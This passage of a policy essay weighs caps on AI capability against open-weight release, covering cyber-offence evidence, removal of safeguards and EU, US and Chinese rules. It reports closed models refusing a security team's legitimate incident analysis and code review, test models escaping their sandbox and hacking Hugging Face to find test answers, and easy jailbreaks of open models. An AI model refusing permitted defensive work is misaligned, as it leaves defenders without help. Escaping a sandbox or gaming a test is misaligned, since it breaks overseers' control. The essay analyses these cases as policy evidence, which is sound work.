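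Altman and Brockman intend the limit to be loosened, and the free base model would lose much of its value whenever that happened. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods they were not yet allowed to use, and could then improve very quickly once the limit changed. The incumbents would probably have the largest stock of such methods. They also have models ready, such as OpenAI's best internal model, which had already reached a loss of 0.732 in November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a limit of 0.76 were lowered to 0.73, OpenAI could sell a model near the new limit almost immediately, while newcomers waited for somebody to train and publish another base model. Fewer and larger changes, announced well in advance, would give open developers more time to prepare.

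### A limit on finished models

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If developers turned the capability score into a fixed limit, incumbents could no longer use post-training to pull ahead on that score. Open developers have been catching up in three to ten months, and once they reached a fixed limit they would not fall behind again. Incumbents would have to compete on price, reliability and the software around the model. This limit would also be harder to evade, because a developer that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie about what its product can do.

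The rule would have to specify how long a model may reason during the test, because the same weights score higher with more computation. It would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise incumbents could keep a stronger model for their own research while everyone else worked with one at the limit.

The greater difficulty is that people can keep training a model after its weights are public. A closed model stays under the limit if its developer stops improving it, but nobody can stop every user of an open one. At Ivanov's rate, a model published exactly at the limit could be about 7 points above it a year later. To stay under the limit for three years, a model would have to start about 21 points below it, which is more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Such a model would be a poor substitute for the incumbents' models. Regulators could allow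 a smaller margin if they also controlled the chips needed for large-scale post-training, as MIRI's draft does. Without that control, they would have to either accept open models gradually passing the limit or forbid the release of any model close to it.

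## Cyberattack and defence: the safety evidence on open release

Whether regulators should allow open models near a cap depends on how much harm people can do with the weights. The best evidence comes from computer security, because testers can check automatically whether an attack worked, and government institutes now run such tests on new models. An open model also helped the victim of a real emergency in 2026 after closed models had refused.

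### How far open models trail at hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest normally require a security expert with ten years' experience. AISI also tested how far models could get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but in the network attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.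 AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations. A model that gets stuck in the attack may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at following a long plan.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's capability index for cyber skills. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests a shorter lag. It reports that the model built a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to attack) in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Chance could easily explain that difference.

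| Estimate | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
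| Exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

Epoch AI's figure is higher than AISI's, but the difference doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer, because the two organisations used different tests and different open models.

The lag matters because defenders can use it to prepare. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. In Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that comparable models have now arrived. They are also cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

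A model's size is a poor guide to its skill at hacking. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on many general tests, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind them when AISI and CAISI tested it on cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, yet in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open model. Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Under a limit on training compute, K3 would probably have counted as the more dangerous of the two.

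### What GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take so much time and skill that few attackers tried.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work by itself (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It was initially instructed to look for fixes that users did not have yet, then worked alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor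 clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. An attacker would face some of these costs too, but only once. The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Google's Chrome withstood similar attempts that cost about $100,000, though Ament and colleagues warn that a better model or better instructions might have succeeded.

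In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, a closed model, had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. This success rate cannot be compared directly with GLM-5.3's, because GLM-5.3 could choose among all the unreleased fixes for each version and needed only one success per version. Less than five months after the Axios report, Epoch AI showed that a model anyone can download could do similar work.

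Ament and colleagues urge software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 never took more than two days.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The operator of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them with a separate program, ban users, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can run it without the developer's involvement, so the developer can't see what people ask it or switch it off. Deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies.

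Epoch AI ran its Firefox test through commercial hosts, including Z.ai itself. It presented its requests as a security exercise, and none of the hosts refused them. Better monitoring might have caught an attacker who did the same, but attackers can avoid the hosts altogether by running the model themselves. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 0.75 terabytes, so it fits on the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Renting them for 48 hours at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1,500, although such a small cluster might need longer to finish the job.

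Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training stays in effect when the weights are released. However, refusal is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, and a user can weaken it with a small amount of further training without removing the dangerous knowledge. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes.

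So far many open models have been easy to misuse even without such changes. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks with simple techniques that failed against Claude. This was Anthropic comparing a rival's product with its own, but government testers had similar experiences. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again. K3 helped with attacks without objecting. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to cooperate (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

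Z.ai took one precaution with GLM-5.3 by holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model. That is very little time to repair software around the world, and much less than the several months that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

### When closed models refused to help a defender

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, with their usual refusals reduced and some monitoring switched off. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later without knowing who the attacker was.

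The company's security team asked Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the records of the attack. The models blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Running the model locally kept the analysis from sending the stolen passwords in the records outside the company.

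Andrew Ng, whose company publishes The Batch, describes a similar experience. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in its own software. One stopped partway through, and the other offered to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng says that several security officers have complained to him about such refusals.

Supporters of open models can fairly point out that the attackers in this case were closed models. Keeping their weights private did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself had loosened the safeguards. But OpenAI could tighten its test environment afterwards, which it could not have done if thousands of strangers had been running the same models.

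OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fewer restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another article in The Batch, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking. Registration should work for a well-known company that signs up before it is attacked. It is less useful to a small organisation that discovers a break-in overnight, or to one in a country that the American developers don't serve. Registration also lets incumbents decide which security companies can use the best tools, which is a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure.

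GLM-5.2 was enough for the investigation even though it was worse at hacking than the models that had broken in, because reading the records of an attack takes less skill than carrying one out. Defenders might therefore get much of what they need from open models that are some way below the cap. But when searching for unknown flaws, a defender with a weaker model may miss what an attacker with a stronger one can find.

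### Whether wide access favours attackers or defenders

Attackers have traditionally had the advantage in computer security. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that defenders have to protect every part of a program, while an attacker needs only one weakness. Mozilla never expected to find every flaw in Firefox and tried instead to make attacks too expensive for most people. Then Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in the browser. Mozilla now argues that an attacker could profit from months of costly work on a single flaw only because defenders had no cheap way to find it. If machines make discovery cheap for everyone, developers can find and repair flaws first (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

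Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can repair flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. Epoch AI's test exploited the delay between those two steps. Browsers are among the easier cases because most update themselves. Many companies have to test a repair and then stop their systems to install it. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not repaired.

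Mozilla found the flaws with a closed model that Anthropic gave only to chosen partners, so its success also doesn't show that everybody should have such a model. Restricted access worked well for Mozilla, a large software maker. The case for open weights rests on the many projects that Anthropic didn't choose, including small ones whose code large companies rely on.

Evidence from actual attacks is still thin. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. This is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it would be for a closed model. Anthropic can search its records for misuse of Claude, whereas an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips leaves no such record with Z.ai.

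By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October", followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert takes the strain on security teams as a sign that people are working hard to repair the internet. Defenders disclose many flaws themselves, so disclosures can rise without a rise in attacks. It is also unclear from the disclosures how many of the flaws were found with open models. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, which seems right on this evidence.

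The balance may be much worse for defenders in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued this in July 2026 in response to a letter from technology companies supporting open models. The companies wrote that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody can vaccinate 200 million people in the few days Mozilla needs to send a repair to that many users.

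How much this matters depends on what stops people from making such weapons today. If they mainly lack knowledge and someone to help when an experiment fails, a good model removes that obstacle. Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April partly because the model was good at this kind of troubleshooting. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill or getting the materials, open weights add less risk, and governments could do more by making companies that sell DNA check their orders, as Özcan and colleagues recommend. Experiments on biological weapons are too dangerous to settle the question the way Epoch AI could for Firefox. Even so, Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

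### Making open models safer

If safeguards that rely on refusal are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew little about the subject and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

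The result is encouraging, but an attacker could easily go further. By the 6ND formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the chip speed and prices used earlier, this would take one H100 less than nine hours and cost about $17. The same training would cost perhaps ten times as much for one of today's large open models. A state or a well-funded group could afford far more, though it would have to find suitable text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering may do little to hinder an attacker who already has the right documents.

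Modular training is a second approach. The developer confines dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, deletes that part before publishing the weights, and can keep a complete version for trusted users. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Modular training also worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabelled, which is bound to happen with trillions of tokens. Amodei describes newer research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can protect a model as large as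 K3 from a determined attacker.

Both approaches suit biology better than computer security. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding flaws in software takes skills similar to those used in writing it. Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before it published the weights, yet Ament and colleagues expected, based on early benchmark results, that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. Those results may come from the model before Moonshot made the change, but if they don't, removing the data did little to remove the skill.

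Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained copies of them to do harmful things, to see how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. It released the original models after concluding that the copies were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This is a much more realistic test than asking the original model whether it will help. But Özcan and colleagues object that each release adds to what is available, and so makes it easier to justify releasing a slightly stronger model.

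Newcomers benefit if even one developer publishes a model, but attackers also need only one model released without safeguards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, therefore wants the United States to develop better safeguards and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. To pay for this, he proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The money could also help newcomers compete, since investors are reluctant to fund companies that give their main product away. But the plan depends on Chinese developers choosing to adopt the safeguards, even where these make their models slightly less useful.

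### Two ways to set a cap

Governments could set a cap low enough that a model under it is safe for anyone to have, even someone who removes its safeguards and gives it better tools. Open release would suit such a cap well, because newcomers could have a model as good as the law allows and attackers would gain little from it. Scher and colleagues exempt existing models from MIRI's draft treaty for similar reasons.

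The alternative is a higher cap, set where a model is safe only if its developer monitors its use, blocks dangerous requests and can switch it off. Altman and Brockman's proposal suggests this kind of cap, since it ties each limit to adequate safeguards. Openly releasing a model at this level would defeat the purpose of the cap, because the developer could no longer supervise its use. Open models would therefore need a lower limit, and incumbents would keep a permanent lead equal to the gap between the two limits.

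Governments could try to narrow that lead by making incumbents share their weights with approved competitors and hosts, who would supervise use in the same way. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Sharing weights with approved companies would provide some competition, but whoever approves them would decide who may compete. The weights would also be hard to keep secret, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed.

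The boundary between the two kinds of model can also shift after a release. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the general public. Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered safe only with selected partners. Both GLM models use the same base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement came from post-training. A cap on pretraining compute or a limit on pretraining loss would have treated them alike.

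Z.ai made this improvement itself, but other developers had GLM-5.2's weights too, and one with enough skill and chips could have done something similar. Regulators can test an improved closed model before it goes on sale, but nobody has to submit a privately modified open model for testing, and an attacker would not. Regulators would therefore have to leave a margin for later post-training or control the chips needed for it, as they would with a limit on finished models.

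Once developers have repaired the flaws that a model can find, its weights are less dangerous to publish. This is a reason to give defenders a new model first and publish it later, and the delay would set newcomers back less under a compute cap. At the growth rates used earlier, a model published six months late would be behind the leaders by a factor of 3.7 in effective compute without a cap, but only 1.7 with one. Six months would help far less against biological weapons, if Amodei is right that defences take years to build. A model with dangerous biological skills would have to stay closed for much longer, unless its developer could remove those skills in a way that survives retraining.

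## Who can stop a release: rules in the European Union, the United States and China

No country caps training compute yet, but the European Union, the United States and China have all written or drafted rules that depend on a model's training compute or on whether its weights are public. These rules suggest how governments might treat a developer who wants to publish a model near a future cap. The EU regulates what developers offer on its market, while the United States and China try to control what leaves their countries. China's controls matter most for open release because its developers train most of the strongest open models.

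### Lighter European duties that end at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements, since anyone can examine the model directly.

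This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it plans to give the weights away. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model that took less compute but is just as capable.

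The threshold covers the open models that matter most for competition. By the estimates given earlier, Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold amount of training compute, and Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 used about twice that amount. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining falls 3 percent short, but the Act also counts post-training, and 3 × 10²³ FLOP of it would take V4-Pro over the threshold.

Some open-weight models would not qualify for the lighter duties at any size. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is not open source if some commercial users need separate permission. The licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both require large hosts to get such permission.

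Companies that adapt an open model usually escape these duties. Under the guidelines, a company counts as the developer of a new model only if its added training takes more than a third of the original's compute. Singapore's SEA-LION took about 0.3 percent. Cursor used roughly three times as much compute for Composer 2 as the base model had taken, so Composer 2 would count as a new model, and its total of about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would make Cursor subject to the full duties.

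None of this forbids publication, but a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk once it can no longer monitor users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta has until August 2027 to make Llama 3.1 405B comply, because it was on the market before the rules took effect.

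A withdrawal order would not delete copies that people already have, and a foreign developer can leave Europe out of a release. Meta did this in 2025 with Llama 4, whose licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU. European law could therefore deprive European companies of a model while their competitors elsewhere kept using it. Among the developers of large open models, only Mistral is based in the EU and would find it hard to avoid the rules.

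### An American threshold that open releases could raise

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued new rules on advanced chips and the weights of the strongest closed models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes both sets of controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to any other country if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The rule also applied to weights produced abroad (ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*).

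Published weights were exempt from the controls, whatever the model's size, because American export rules generally don't cover published software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls.

A further clause exempted closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced open one. There is little point in guarding weights if a rival country can download better ones. If C_open is the compute of the most advanced open model, a closed model needed a licence only above

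threshold = max(10²⁶, C_open)

When BIS issued the rule, Llama 3.1 405B was the largest well-documented open model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold stood at 10²⁶. If the rule had survived and xAI had published the weights of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have risen fivefold. OpenAI and Anthropic could then have exported any closed model below the new threshold without a licence and without publishing any weights themselves.

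The limit on adapting open models could also rise. According to The National Law Review, a closed model built on published weights stayed exempt until the added training passed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the top open model's compute, whichever was higher. Publishing Grok 4 would have raised that limit to about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold could go up but never down, since nobody can unpublish a model. The clause would have written into law the problem that Özcan and colleagues saw in OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss, where each release made the next one easier to justify. Under a compute cap, it would have ended licensing altogether as soon as one developer published a model trained up to the cap.

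The rule also relied on training compute, which was the wrong measure for the market of 2026. Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on many tests with less than a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so publishing it would not have moved the threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so they would not have needed a licence.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, including its control on model weights. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries treated as second-tier.

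### The dispute of July 2026

American politicians had tried to restrict open models before. SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered open models, drew a backlash, according to Just Security, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. After DeepSeek's success, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all imports of Chinese AI models, including open ones.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its closed models Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A similar order could not have switched off GLM-5.2, because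 copies were already on other people's machines.

The following month officials turned to Chinese open models, and some wanted restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models (Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Press reports suggested that they were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, was certain that the administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, an export blacklist, to protect investment in American frontier models. If Uren was right about the motive, the policy was meant to shield the incumbents.

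On 24 July the technology industry answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published and more than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed. The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but wrote that closed models can fail too and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

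Many of the signatories profit when models are cheap. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang led the campaign, sells the chips that run open models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out such chips, and Fireworks and Together AI host open models. For all of them, as for Meta in 2024, models complement what they sell. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain, since both companies sell closed models, but the letter didn't commit them to publishing anything.

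But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had responded to Kimi by calling open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. His objection is much weaker under a compute cap, because the cap is meant to slow frontier development. It still applies to developers who have to raise money for a training run up to the limit.

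Anthropic was the only frontier developer that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and that banning American companies from using them would address neither of his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. It could do this in secret, and whether it also published weights would make no difference. The other is that somebody will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, which law-abiding American businesses are unlikely to do.

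Anthropic was the developer most open to slowing down and also the one that would not defend open weights without conditions. Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios reports that the next day Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

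### Whether testing would protect the incumbents

Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The company was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to list on the stock market. Amodei responds that testing should apply to both open and closed models but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The exemption works well for most small developers. A company that trains a modest model for one industry, or a university group that fine-tunes an old one, would have no new duties. But the counterweight argument depends on open models about as capable as the incumbents', and those models would have to pass the tests. A cap would make the exemption even less useful, because followers would catch up with the leaders and more developers would have models that need testing.

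The cost of testing should not be a serious obstacle. Even several studies as expensive as Epoch AI's Firefox work would add only a few percent to the estimated cost of a training run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's.

The outcome depends on the standard for passing. Meta lowered Muse Spark's "high risk" rating after counting safeguards that partly depended on keeping the model closed. Testers who took the same approach would have to rate an open version as if someone had removed the safeguards. The same model would then pass if its developer kept it closed and fail if the developer published the weights, even though the law treated open and closed developers alike.

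Incumbents would gain from this, but that doesn't make the test wrong. If a model really would help someone make a biological weapon, keeping it closed is the purpose of the test. If testers overestimate the danger, the test protects incumbents from competition with no benefit to the public. Amodei sensibly says that the decision should depend on the evidence, but incumbents have the most experience with such tests and will have plenty of influence over the standard. A government that wanted to protect competition could have independent institutes set the standard and publish it before developers spend money on training.

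Amodei's other two requests, for chip controls and action on distillation, would hurt the open developers more directly. He wants chip controls mainly for military reasons, but he also hopes they will hamper the training of models that American law can't reach, which include most of the best open ones. The followers would take longer to reach a cap if their compute grew more slowly, and years longer if their chip supply hardly grew. Action on distillation would matter most to developers like MiniMax, which allegedly took far more from Claude than DeepSeek did.

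The two camps are closer on distillation than their quarrel suggested. The signatories also want legal remedies for unlawful copying, as long as ordinary distillation stays legal, and Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of their letter. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but rejects any exemption for them from the duty to reduce risk.

If only the United States required testing, Meta and Amazon would have to prove their open models safe while Chinese developers went on publishing without the test. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global and thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because such weapons threaten China too.

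American courts might also object to a rule that makes developers get permission before publishing. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. Weights differ from source code because a training run produces them and no person can read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether the protection extends to weights, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start.

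### China's draft export controls

Beijing has had good reasons to support open release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot match American computing hardware and partly makes up for this by letting developers worldwide improve its models. Free models also put pressure on American companies' prices.

But the government was already considering limits in July 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their strongest models (CNAS, 2026). One option was to ban public release altogether. Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai, which many people took as an endorsement of open weights. In *Will China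 Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also called for security and control, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. The release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 therefore suggests that officials found the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself is more likely to do so. His article appeared just as GLM-5.3 was making that threat more serious.

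On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Chinese law bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

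The commerce ministry's answers to journalists, in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), explain how the draft would treat each way of taking a restricted model abroad.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| Publishing the weights | Near-automatic licence |
| Running the model on the company's own cloud overseas | Eligible for an automatic licence |
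| Installing the model for a customer overseas | Licence required |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Not covered |

On paper this is generous to open developers, because a Chinese company could publish a restricted model more easily than install a private copy at a foreign bank. The American government did almost the reverse. Its 2025 rule did not restrict published weights, and its order of June 2026 treated access to a hosted model as an export.

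Whether a developer can get the easy licence for open release depends on how officials classify its model. The draft restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and prohibits AI systems that generate and modify malicious code. A model like GLM-5.3 could arguably fall under either heading. The ministry says that most items on the list have precise technical limits. But if officials decided that a general coding model fell under the prohibited heading, its developer could not get the licence. That risk gives Chinese companies another reason to remove hacking data before publishing a model, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

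Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An interim rule took effect on the day of publication. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, and must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

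Releases have continued under the interim rule. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, and Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Alibaba kept the larger Qwen4-Max closed, but it had commercial reasons to do that regardless of the rule.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as showing that Beijing can stop open releases, even if it isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* also sees a possible shift in China's long support for open models. Both readings fit the text. An automatic licence restricts nobody today, but it creates a list, a registration system and an official who issues the licence. To stop a future model, the ministry would only have to end automatic licensing.

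### Which governments could end open release

| Government | New releases | Use of weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| China | Can block those of Chinese developers | Little control outside China |
| United States | Can probably block those of American developers, if the courts agree | Can ban use by American companies, including cloud hosts |
| European Union | Can keep a model off its own market | Can restrict supply within the EU |

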